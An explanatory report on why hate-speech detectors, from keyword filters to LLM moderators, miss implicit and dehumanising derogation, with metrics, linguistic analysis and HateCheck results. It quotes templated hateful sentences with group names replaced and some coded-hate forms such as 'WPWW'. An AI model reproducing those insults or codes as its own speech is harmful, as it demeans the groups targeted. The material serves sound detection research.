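# Implicit and dehumanising derogation in automated hate-speech detection

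## What implicit and dehumanising derogation are, and how text is screened for them

Automated hate-speech detection is the use of software to find text that attacks people for belonging to a group. Social media companies use it to decide which posts to remove or to pass to a human reviewer, and researchers use it to measure how much abuse a site carries. The attacks take quite different forms. In these three examples, [GROUP] stands for any ethnic, religious or similar group and [SLUR] for an insulting name for its members:

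- "He's just another [SLUR]."
- "[GROUP] belong in a zoo."
- "[GROUP] are vermin."

A list of slurs is enough to catch the sentence with the slur. But the zoo sentence contains no hostile word, and pest controllers use the word "vermin" every day. The claim at issue is that sentences like the zoo and "vermin" ones are the hardest hate speech for machines to detect.

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Understanding Abuse* that abuse which hides its nature is generally harder for both human annotators and machine learning. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of detection methods, says that open abuse of a particular person is fairly easy to detect, while implicit abuse and abuse of whole groups are not. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) makes the same point about the algorithms that platforms now run. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, extends it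 to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Its report *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among their known weak points.

These mostly state the claim without testing it, and tests are scarcer than one might expect. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy, which found that only 30.4% of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025 fully addressed implicit hate.

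### The basic terms

Hate speech has no single definition. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Its list of protected characteristics is age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, adds caste and serious disease, and counts age only in combination with another characteristic. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) leaves men, white people and heterosexuals out of the scope of its dataset. Whether a sentence counts as hate speech can therefore depend on which definition is used.

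Toxicity differs from hate speech. Perspective API, a free scoring service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object to studies that use the toxicity score to measure hate speech without mentioning the difference. The difference matters for implicit hate because a polite sentence can still convey that [GROUP] are inferior.

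Derogation is language that demeans or insults a group, or a person as a member of it. It is implicit when the reader must infer it because no slur, open insult or threat expresses it. A slur is a word conventionally used to insult members of a particular group. Negative trait attribution means saying or implying that a group is stupid, dirty, criminal or otherwise bad by nature. It can be explicit ("[GROUP] are thieves") or implicit ("Count your change if a [GROUP] serves you").

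Dehumanisation means presenting people as less than human or as lacking human qualities. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) describes a range from calling people dogs or monkeys to denying that certain people can feel pain. A dehumanising metaphor describes people in terms used for animals, pests, disease or objects. Text can also dehumanise without metaphor, as in "[GROUP] don't feel pain the way we do". Counter-speech quotes or mentions hate to reject it. For example, "Anyone who calls [GROUP] vermin should be ashamed" contains nearly all the words of the original insult, so a detector that relies on those words alone can mistake it for hate.

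### Where implicit and dehumanising overlap

Waseem and colleagues classify abusive language by whether it targets a particular person or entity (directed) or a whole category of people (generalised), and by whether it is explicit or implicit. A slur aimed at a named user is directed and explicit. Gushing praise for the intelligence of a beauty-pageant contestant who has just fumbled a question is directed and implicit. A post that applies a slur to an entire ethnic group is generalised and explicit. One of their examples of generalised and implicit abuse is a remark that "most of them" come north and are only good at mowing lawns, where the reader has to work out who "they" are before seeing any insult. Another uses the name of a video-calling program as code for a slur.

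Dehumanisation is independent of both questions. "[GROUP] are vermin" is dehumanising and explicit, since the sentence states the insult. "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" is dehumanising and implicit, since the reader has to add that zoos are for animals and then draw the conclusion. Much implicit derogation does not dehumanise its target. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", which implies only inferiority. "[GROUP] are stupid" is explicit but not dehumanising.

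Papers differ on where to draw the line between explicit and implicit abuse. *Tackling Online Abuse* and *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* both list metaphor among the marks of implicit abuse, which would make the vermin sentence implicit. Röttger and colleagues classify "are a pest" as explicit dehumanisation and "belong in a zoo" as implicit derogation. Their distinction seems more useful for testing detection systems, because a system can learn that "vermin" is an insult much as it learns any other insult, whereas the zoo sentence contains no such word. Because usage varies, a published score for "implicit hate" may or may not include animal metaphors.

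The labels in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset cause a different confusion. Trained annotators wrote the dataset's 41,255 entries, many of them to cause classifier errors, and from the second round onwards they labelled every hateful entry as one of five types.

| Type in the dataset | What it covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Derogation | Explicitly attacking, demonising, demeaning or insulting a group | 9,907 |
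| Animosity | Abuse of a group in an implicit or subtle manner | 3,439 |
| Dehumanization | Treating people as less than human, often as insects, germs or rats | 906 |
| Threatening language | Intending, supporting or encouraging harm to a group | 606 |
| Support for hateful entities | Praising or justifying hateful actions, organisations or people | 207 |

"Derogation" here covers only explicit attacks. Implicit derogation is classed as "animosity", so the animosity score is the relevant one for it. Each entry can have only one type, so a subtly dehumanising sentence has to be labelled either "animosity" or "dehumanization", and two careful annotators could choose differently. The counts don't show how common each type is online, because the entries come from people working to an assignment.

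### Three kinds of system

A keyword filter flags any text that contains a word or phrase on a list. Waseem and colleagues thought dictionaries might suit explicit abuse, but warned that a listed word alone should not decide whether a text is abusive. They doubted that anyone could build a practical dictionary for implicit abuse, and the three opening sentences show why. The filter catches the slur. It can catch "vermin" if someone adds the word, but it will then also flag advice about mice. Adding "zoo" would be absurd because most uses of the word are harmless.

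A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples. People mark thousands of texts as hateful or harmless, and training adjusts the model until its output matches their labels. The model then gives any new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) stresses that such a classifier is never given the written policy and has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If the examples contain little implicit hate, the inferred rule may well leave it out. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) warns that collecting posts by searching for known abusive words produces examples with little implicit hate.

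Perspective has been the best-known classifier, with 500 million requests a day at its peak. It takes a short text without the surrounding conversation and scores it on several attributes, of which "identity attack" is the closest to hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's closing date, so many of the published results on implicit hate concern a product that will soon be unavailable.

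An LLM moderator is a large language model that judges content. The simplest form is a general model given a prompt that contains the policy and the post and asks for a verdict. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) includes three such models for comparison (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), each prompted with a 14-category policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a study built around the policy of the social network Bluesky, covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

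A moderation endpoint is an online service that takes a text and returns a verdict under the provider's own categories. OpenAI offers a free one that returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. "Hate" is one category, but hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players in the documentation's example, counts as harassment. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic blocking decisions. It also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to reset their cutoffs. Sources disagree on whether the service is an LLM moderator. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) places it in the new LLM-based generation, while OpenAI counted its Moderation API among the traditional classifiers in October 2025.

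Open guard models are language models trained for moderation that anyone can download. They differ in where their policy comes from. Qwen3Guard has a built-in policy. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy from the user and writes out its reasoning about the post before giving a conclusion. Meta's Llama Guard comes with a fixed list of hazards, but *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) notes that an administrator can supply a different policy in the prompt. Google's ShieldGemma takes a policy and a text and returns the probability of a "Yes" to the question of whether the text breaks the policy. Several of these models are an awkward fit for screening social network posts because their makers built them to check conversations between people and chatbots, which are a different sort of text.

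A model that reasons from a written policy might be the answer to implicit hate, since it could in principle infer that a post linking people to zoos compares them to animals and so expresses contempt. But OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over every post on a platform takes too much time and computing. For some subjects, such as self-harm, the company runs a small, fast classifier first and uses the reasoning model to review only the posts it flags. In a hate-speech pipeline built this way, an implicit post that the small classifier scored near zero would never reach the reasoning model, even if that model could have detected it.

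Platforms are part-way through the change to LLMs. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement "over the next few years", giving scams and illegal content as its main examples. The Oversight Board wrote in October that Meta and other companies were moving towards LLMs.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a system screens 100 posts, and the gold label (the answer the dataset treats as correct) is "hateful" for 20 of them.

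| | System flags | System passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless posts | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The other eight are misses, or false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are in fact hateful: 12 of 16, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

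F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

The same calculation for the "harmless" class gives about 0.93, and macro F1, the unweighted average of the two classes' scores, is about 0.80.

All these numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which the system treats a post as hateful. Suppose the same system, with a lower threshold, flags 16 of the hateful posts and 12 of the harmless ones. Recall rises to 80% and the false positive rate triples to 15%, but F1 is still 0.67. Users whose harmless posts are repeatedly removed would notice the change, but a ranking by F1 score would not show it. Researchers also don't agree on where to set the threshold. For Perspective's identity-attack score, Röttger and colleagues used 0.5, and Chance and Chang used 0.7.

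Precision also depends on how rare hateful posts are. If only 20 of 10,000 posts were hateful, the system with its original recall and false positive rate would flag 12 hateful posts and 499 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 75% to about 2%.

Overall recall can hide poor detection of implicit hate. If ten of the 20 hateful posts contained slurs and ten were implicit, a recall of 60% could mean that the system caught all ten posts with slurs but only two of the implicit ones. Reporting recall separately for each kind of hate would show this. The report also needs a false positive rate, preferably measured on harmless sentences with similar wording, because a system that flags everything has perfect recall on implicit derogation.

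### What "hardest" can mean

The claim most often means that the same system, at the same threshold, has lower recall on implicit or dehumanising posts than on slurs, threats and open insults, so it misses a larger share of them. This sense matters most to the people the posts attack.

It can also mean that systems confuse dehumanisation with similar categories. Saffari and colleagues found that the models they tested often mixed it up with other kinds of hate, such as open insult. If a platform removes all hate alike, mislabelling "[GROUP] are vermin" as another kind of hate makes no difference, because the post is still removed. The label matters when the rules treat kinds of hate differently. Meta protects immigrants, as immigrants, only from its most severe tier of attacks, which includes comparisons to insects but not insults about intelligence, which are in the tier below. So if [GROUP]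 are immigrants, "[GROUP] are cockroaches" breaks the rules and "[GROUP] are stupid" does not, and a moderator that cannot tell dehumanisation from trait attribution will get one of them wrong.

The last possibility is that people agree least about these posts. Vidgen and colleagues remark that animosity, their implicit type, tends to produce more disagreement among annotators. Where annotators split, the gold label depends partly on who did the labelling, and a "miss" may only mean that the model's label matched the minority's. This is much less of a concern for the vermin sentence, which hardly anyone would defend as harmless, than for the remark about someone's background, which a reader could take as contempt or as clumsy sympathy. A low score on sentences like that remark could come from a weak model or from doubtful gold labels, and recall alone is not enough to determine which.

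## Why the hostile meaning is hard to find in the words

Even with perfect gold labels, there are good reasons to expect low scores on implicit derogation. The first comes from how people understand each other.

### From a zoo to contempt

Linguists distinguish what a sentence literally means from what a speaker conveys by using it, and they call meaning that is conveyed but not stated an implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Alan concludes that she isn't going, though she never said so. He infers this from his question, her answer, the assumption that she was responding to him, and the knowledge that going to a party isn't work.

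"[GROUP] belong in a zoo" works in much the same way:

1. **Literal content.** The proper place for [GROUP] is a zoo. None of the words is an insult, and the same frame gives "Pandas belong in a zoo" and "This map belongs in a museum".
2. **Background knowledge.** Zoos keep animals in enclosures. People go there to look at the animals or to look after them, and then they go home.
3. **Mismatch.** As a claim about where a whole group of people should live, the sentence is absurd. A reader who assumes that the writer meant something by it looks for another meaning.
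4. **Comparison.** The residents of a zoo are animals, so the reader concludes that the writer is presenting [GROUP] as animals.
5. **Contempt.** In comparisons like this one animals rank below people, and a cage is for a creature that nobody would trust with its freedom. The writer therefore despises [GROUP].

Readers do all this immediately and without effort, but only the first step depends on the words alone. A few more words can also remove the hostile meaning. "[GROUP] belong in a zoo, nobody is better with elephants" is clumsy praise. "Year 5 belong in a zoo", in reply to a question about school trips, is a suggestion for where to take the class.

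This lets the writer deny the hostile meaning. If Barb does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying to him. Similarly, someone challenged over the zoo sentence can answer that they never called anybody an animal, which is literally true.

### Other ways to imply an insult

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, tried to find out what implicit abuse consists of. They drew 500 posts from each of five English datasets, choosing posts that were labelled "abusive" but contained no word from a lexicon of abusive words, and sorted all 2,500 by hand. The shares below are averages over the five datasets, and group names in the examples have been replaced.

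| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Group shown as perpetrators | "[GROUP] steal everything" | 15.0% |
| Other stereotype | "[GROUP] are good at making money" | 12.4% |
| Joke | A riddle with a demeaning answer | 8.7% |
| Call for action | "He should be given 5000 volts!" | 2.8% |
| Dehumanisation | "A wild flock of [GROUP] is grazing outside" | 1.9% |
| Euphemism | "[GROUP] are not very smart" | 1.8% |
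| Rhetorical question | "Did Stevie Wonder choose these 'models'?" | 1.4% |
| Comparison | "You sing like a dying bird" | 0.4% |
| Sarcasm | Mock praise for watching sport with a woman | 0.4% |
| Other, needing world knowledge | "She still thinks she matters" | 16.8% |
| Unknown | "Ouch!" | 23.9% |
| Explicit after all, with a word the lexicon lacked | | 14.5% |

Fewer than 50 of the 2,500 posts were dehumanising. That category includes sentences that equate a group with monkeys, which are explicit by this report's definition.

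In a degrading comparison, the reader has to work out which property the two things share. *Implicitly abusive comparisons* (Wiegand, Geulig and Ruppenhofer, 2021) gives the example "Your hair looks like you have been electrocuted". Electrocution is a misfortune, and the reader sees the insult only by picturing the hair. "You look like your brother" has similar grammar but usually insults nobody. The 0.4% in the table probably understates how common such insults are. In a general collection of comparisons, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder found that two-thirds of the negative ones aimed at a person were abusive, and about 75% of the abusive ones were implicit.

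"[GROUP] don't raise their children" is a generic, a statement about a kind with no "all" or "most" in it. One devoted [GROUP] parent doesn't refute it, just as penguins don't refute "birds fly". The reader takes it as a claim about what [GROUP] are like, adds the norm that parents should raise their children, and concludes that neglect is a trait of the group. "[GROUP] can't find childcare this year" is also negative, but it describes circumstances. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that software could use this difference, since stereotypes tend to describe habits and harmless negative sentences more often describe a particular moment.

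Some generic statements insult only certain groups. "Belong in the kitchen" is a familiar insult when said of women but puzzling when said of a religious group, so a system has to know which stereotypes are associated with which groups. Wiegand and colleagues expected accusations of crime to be easier to detect, because accusing any group of theft discredits it.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. In one joke in their paper, the question is why there are no [GROUP] on *Star Trek*, and the answer is that they "don't work in the future either". The word "either" presupposes that [GROUP] don't work now. The teller never says outright that they are lazy, so anyone who wants to object has to challenge an unstated claim.

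Euphemism relies on readers knowing that people soften insults. The only evaluative word in "[GROUP] are not very smart" is "smart", which is a compliment. The sentence could literally describe people of average intelligence, but most readers will understand it to mean "stupid".

Recognising other implicit hate depends more on knowing the vocabulary than on inference. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, list six ways of encoding hate: irony, metaphor, pun, idiom, abbreviation and argot (a community's private language). The abbreviation "WPWW", for example, stands for "White Pride World Wide". A filter can catch it once somebody adds it to the filter's word list, at least until users change the code.

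*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* sorts implicit hate by the information a judge needs to recognise it. "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" makes no sense until the reader recognises a possible allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard. Calling a woman "brave" for her outfit could be praise or mockery, depending on the situation. But the paper classes a sentence telling Black people to go back to the cotton fields as "shallow", because its meaning is so widely known that a small classifier can handle it. That sentence is built very much like the zoo sentence. An insult can therefore meet the definition of implicit and still be easy to detect for a system that has processed it often enough.

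### Two ways of denying that people are human

The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in *Dehumanization* (2006) that earlier writers had rarely explained what "humanness" was before discussing its denial. He proposed two senses of the word. Uniquely human traits, such as refinement, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought, separate people from animals. Human nature is what is typical of people at their core, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of their own, even if animals share some of it. In three studies, Haslam and colleagues asked participants to rate personality traits on both senses. The two ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, which suggests that people have two separate ideas of humanness.

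Haslam calls the denial of uniquely human traits animalistic dehumanisation. The speaker looks down on people as coarse, childlike and driven by appetite, like animals, and tends to feel disgust and contempt for them. Haslam calls the denial of human nature mechanistic dehumanisation. Here the speaker sees people as cold and interchangeable, like machines or objects, and tends to feel distant and indifferent.

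Neither form requires an insult. Haslam describes research on "infra-humanisation", in which people credit their own group with more of the complex emotions they think only humans have. They do this without comparing anyone to an animal and without any conflict between the groups. In text, it might appear as a long series of articles in which one group grieves and hopes while the other only gets angry, though no single sentence would break a moderation rule.

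The difference in feeling may matter more for detection than the difference in theory. Disgust has a rich vocabulary ("filthy", "infest", "breed"), so animalistic text often contains words that signal it. Indifference can read like routine administration. Apart from the group's name, "Process the [GROUP] in batches and ship the surplus back" uses only language that a warehouse manager might use about stock.

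### Four signs that software can measure

Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, used software to measure four signs of dehumanisation in *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people from 1986 to 2015. They took the signs from the psychological literature.

**Negative evaluation.** A lexicon rates the "valence" of 20,000 words from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant), and a paragraph's score is the average over its listed words. The score doesn't reflect whom the unpleasantness concerns. "A violently attacked B" scores low even if the writer sympathises with B. The researchers therefore added a lexicon of 900 verbs that estimates the writer's attitude to each party. For "attack", it gives −0.6 for the attacker and +0.23 for the victim.

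Their third method uses word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, fitted to a large body of text so that words used in similar surroundings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two words *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value near 1 means the two words appear in very similar contexts. Mendelsohn and colleagues fitted embeddings to each year of the newspaper, found the 500 words closest to a group's name, and averaged the valence of those words.

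To measure denial of agency, the researchers used another lexicon, which marks nearly 2,000 verbs by how much control they give their subject. For example, "searched for" implies high agency and "waited for" implies low agency. They calculated the share of a group's verbs that imply high agency. They also averaged the "dominance" ratings of the 500 neighbouring words, where "powerful" rates high and "frail" low.

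The moral disgust score is the cosine between the embedding of the group's name and the average embedding of some thirty words and word stems, such as "disgust" and "sin". Frequent words have more weight in the average.

The method for the vermin metaphor is the same, with words such as "rats", "cockroaches" and "termites". The set of words leaves out the singular "mouse" because this kind of embedding has one list of numbers per spelling, and the other senses of "mouse" were more common.

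When crowd workers rated sample paragraphs, their judgements supported the embedding measures for every sign except denial of agency.

These tools suit the study of a newspaper over thirty years, but they would do little to detect the hostility in the zoo sentence. "Belong" and "zoo" are not unpleasant words, zoo animals are not vermin, and an embedding describes how a group's name is used across a whole collection of text, not in one post. Averaging word scores can also mislead, because the valence lexicon rates family words very highly ("mother" scores 0.931). A paragraph about a girl whose friend was not allowed to visit her father's home because he was gay scored 0.776, which is strongly positive. The word "children" would similarly raise the score of "[GROUP] don't raise their children".

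The measures also don't separate the writer's views from those of people in the story. Only three paragraphs in the LGBTQ coverage explicitly mentioned vermin, and all three criticised the comparison.

### Worn and open metaphors

Newspapers write of a "flood" of migrants, and propagandists call people cockroaches. Both are metaphors that describe people as something else. *When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) studies metaphors about immigration drawn from seven sources: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. Each source suggests its own remedy, such as building barriers against floods or exterminating vermin.

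Many speakers use the water metaphor "waves of immigration" without noticing that it is a metaphor, and writers who favour immigration use it too. Readers can see that a writer who calls immigrants "cockroaches" has chosen the metaphor deliberately, and this can work against the writer. Mendelsohn and Budak cite an experiment in which animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration sentiments and policies.

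An open metaphor, which puts the name of a pest next to the name of a group, should be fairly easy to detect because a classifier can learn that pattern. A worn metaphor such as "flood" is so common in neutral reporting that a system which flagged it would flag a good part of the news. Many people wouldn't call it derogation, and leaving it unflagged may be the right decision under most policies. The difficult cases lie in between, where the writer describes people as behaving like an animal or other organism without naming it. Wiegand and colleagues found posts in which people "waddle" around the streets or "mushroom out of the ground".

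Mendelsohn and Budak's own method shows how much of the work the context has to do. They ask an LLM to pick out metaphorical words, then add a measure of how closely the whole tweet resembles typical uses of the metaphor:

score = (number of metaphorical expressions) / ln(number of words + 1) + cosine similarity

A six-word tweet with one water metaphor gets 1 / ln 7 ≈ 0.51 from the first term. An earlier version of the second term compared tweets with the bare word "water", but this gave too much weight to literal water, as in news of migrants crossing the sea. Short sample sentences such as "they flood in" replaced the bare word.

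### Where each kind of system goes wrong

Keyword filters miss implicit abuse because it often contains no word to match. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder found a word from their lexicon in only 32.7% of the abusive posts in a set of 15,000 Facebook posts, so a filter built on that lexicon would have missed the rest. Adding whole phrases such as "belong in a zoo" catches only those phrases, and "Has the zoo noticed that its [GROUP] are missing?" would still get through.

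Trained classifiers learn whatever distinguishes posts labelled hateful from the rest. The simplest kind gives every word a weight and scores a post by adding up the weights of its words. "Belong" and "work" are ordinary words with weights near zero, so "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" and "[GROUP] work in a zoo" get almost the same score, and nearly any threshold will flag both or pass both. More advanced classifiers take account of how words combine and could separate the two, but they need training examples that show the contrast. These are scarce because of how researchers collect data.

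Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, quote an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, finding 1,000 abusive examples by random sampling would mean labelling between 33,000 and a million tweets. Researchers therefore search for material that is likely to be abusive. Searching by topic finds more implicit abuse than searching for abusive words, but the examples it finds are concentrated on the chosen topic.

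One popular Twitter dataset contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. The words most strongly associated with abuse in it included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were abusive. A single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in the original dataset, so a classifier could do well by learning one person's style.

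A high score on a dataset of implicit abuse may therefore have little to do with a classifier's ability to detect such abuse. The same classifier reached a macro F1 of 80.5 on held-out tweets from the football dataset, but only between 53 and 62 on five other datasets. Classifiers trained on either of two large collections of mostly explicit abuse, from Wikipedia and Twitter, still scored about 85 when tested on the other.

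Newer datasets had similar faults. In 2021, Wiegand and colleagues examined a dataset that combined several sources and found that 93.8% of its posts mentioning Jews were abusive, so a classifier could label most of these posts correctly by flagging every mention of Jews. More than 40% of the implicit abuse they sampled from the dataset was jokes, mostly a question followed by a short answer, and a classifier could learn to recognise that format without understanding the jokes.

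LLM moderators can often infer the hostile meaning because their training text covers zoos, cages and the history of racist comparisons, but they can still let the post through.

A detection system may lack context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that most detection research has given the system only the post itself. "They belong in a zoo" could refer to pandas or to people, depending on the post above it, and a model that hasn't received that post can't recover it by reasoning. However, Wiegand and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which adding the neighbouring posts made classification worse, although that study predates current LLMs. According to *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, an LLM that reasons about a hidden reference without outside knowledge often invents facts, while looking up facts about a sarcastic remark can obscure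 the sarcasm with irrelevant material.

The model may also have been trained or prompted to call only open hostility hateful. It can then describe the comparison with animals correctly and still answer "not hateful". Where a service returns a score, a high threshold has a similar effect.

The definition in the prompt may also exclude the zoo sentence. If it describes derogation as "explicitly" attacking a group, as Vidgen and colleagues' label does, a model that follows the prompt will not flag the sentence.

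These misses all look the same if you see only the model's decision. A simple check is to ask the model what the writer thinks of [GROUP]. If it answers "that they are animals" but still doesn't flag the post, a model that reasons better probably won't help, but a clearer policy might.

### What this predicts

If the account is right, tests should show several things:

- Systems that depend on words should miss more zoo sentences than vermin sentences. If a system does equally badly on both, the absence of a hostile word isn't the explanation.
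- The same systems should give similar scores to "belong in a zoo" and "work in a zoo". A good LLM should separate them.
- When the test posts come from a new source, a trained classifier should lose more recall on implicit abuse than on explicit abuse.
- An LLM should miss fewer implicit posts when the prompt includes the preceding conversation and a definition that expressly covers implied comparisons. Misses that survive both changes suggest that the model really did fail to draw the inference.
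- Mechanistic dehumanisation should be harder to detect than animalistic, because it has less vocabulary of its own.

Systems that rely on words will probably also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text that quotes hate, which is common. In 2021 Wiegand and colleagues sampled 50 tweets containing the clause "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that 76% only reported the claim and clearly opposed it.

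Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this distinction with hateful statements and expert-written replies that often repeated part of the original wording. Perspective's identity-attack score wrongly flagged 21% of the replies and missed 33% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, now several generations old, wrongly flagged 9% and missed 20%. The small sample leaves a margin of error of five percentage points or more on each figure.

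Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the writer was using the harmful words or mentioning them. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had answered this question wrongly and 4.5% of those where it had answered correctly, with hate speech and misinformation combined.

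## Results from hand-written test sentences

The zoo sentence comes from HateCheck, a collection of short English sentences that Röttger and colleagues wrote to find which kinds of hate speech a system misses. HateCheck gives a separate score for each of its 29 functional tests, whereas an ordinary test set gives one score for a mixture of posts. The separate scores can show whether a system that misses zoo sentences also misses vermin sentences, slurs or threats.

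### How HateCheck works

Röttger and colleagues began with 59 abilities that a detector might need. They took these from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. They kept only abilities they could test with a single piece of text and a clear gold label. They excluded humour because there was no broad agreement on when a joke is hateful.

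Eighteen of the 29 tests use hateful sentences, covering derogation, threats, slurs, swearing, negation ("[GROUP] lives do not matter"), hate phrased as a question or an opinion, and misspellings. The other 11 use harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love [GROUP]" differs from "I hate [GROUP]" by one word, and "You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting" repeats an insult in order to object to it. A system that flags every sentence containing the group's name or the word "disgusting" will fail these tests.

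The researchers made most of the sentences from templates, such as "[GROUP] belong in a zoo", by filling the gap with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators labelled each sentence and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers removed the few doubtful sentences and all others from the same templates. This left 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 harmless.

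### What the suite counts as implicit

Four of the tests cover derogation. Three cover explicit forms: strong negative emotion ("I hate [GROUP]"), very negative attributes ("[GROUP] are disgusting") and dehumanisation ("[GROUP] are scum"). The fourth covers implicit derogation and includes the zoo sentence.

The line between explicit dehumanisation and implicit derogation is debatable. "Swarms of [GROUP] are infesting our government" counts as explicit dehumanisation, although it never names an insect. "[GROUP] who are sick should be taken to a vet, not a doctor" counts as implicit. Arguably, both sentences leave the reader to make the comparison with animals. The difference is that a classifier can learn to associate "swarms" and "infesting" with hate, but not "vet".

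The implicit test also covers less than its name suggests. At least seven of its 20 templates rank people beside or below animals, for example with claims that a dog is smarter than any [GROUP] or that scientists should try new drugs on [GROUP] before trying them on animals. In the real posts that Wiegand and colleagues sorted, accusations and stereotypes were far more common than dehumanisation. The test is therefore a much better measure of how well a system detects implied dehumanisation than of how well it detects remarks like "Count your change if a [GROUP] serves you". Several templates also contain a word with negative connotations, such as "landfill" or "cages", which a word-based system can respond to.

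### Four systems from 2020 and 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested two classifiers they had trained themselves and two commercial products. Their classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained BERT A on about 25,000 labelled tweets and BERT B on about 100,000, and only 5% to 6% of the tweets in each set were hateful. The products were Perspective, tested in December 2020, and SiftNinja, a moderation service from the company Two Hat, tested in January 2021. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system labelled correctly in 11 of the 29 tests.

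| Test | Gold label | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Very negative attributes | Hateful | 88.6 | 84.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| Explicit dehumanisation | Hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct threats | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
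| Slurs | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Extra spaces ("k i l l") | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No [GROUP] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Neutral mentions of a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

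The derogation tests support the usual claim that implicit hate speech is harder to detect than explicit hate speech. Every system did worse on implicit derogation than on explicit dehumanisation, by 10 to 20 percentage points, as you would expect if the systems depended on hostile words. No system did better on implicit derogation than on any of the three explicit tests, though SiftNinja scored zero on both implicit derogation and very negative attributes.

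But three of the four systems did even worse on slurs, which are supposed to be the easy case. One likely reason is that a classifier has to have been trained on a slur to recognise it, and some slurs are rare. Another is that both sets of training tweets had a separate label for language that was offensive or abusive but not hateful, and the researchers treated those tweets as harmless. If many of them contained slurs, the classifiers would have learned that slurs are often acceptable. The form of the sentences may matter too, because "You are just a [SLUR] to me" doesn't contain the ordinary name of any group.

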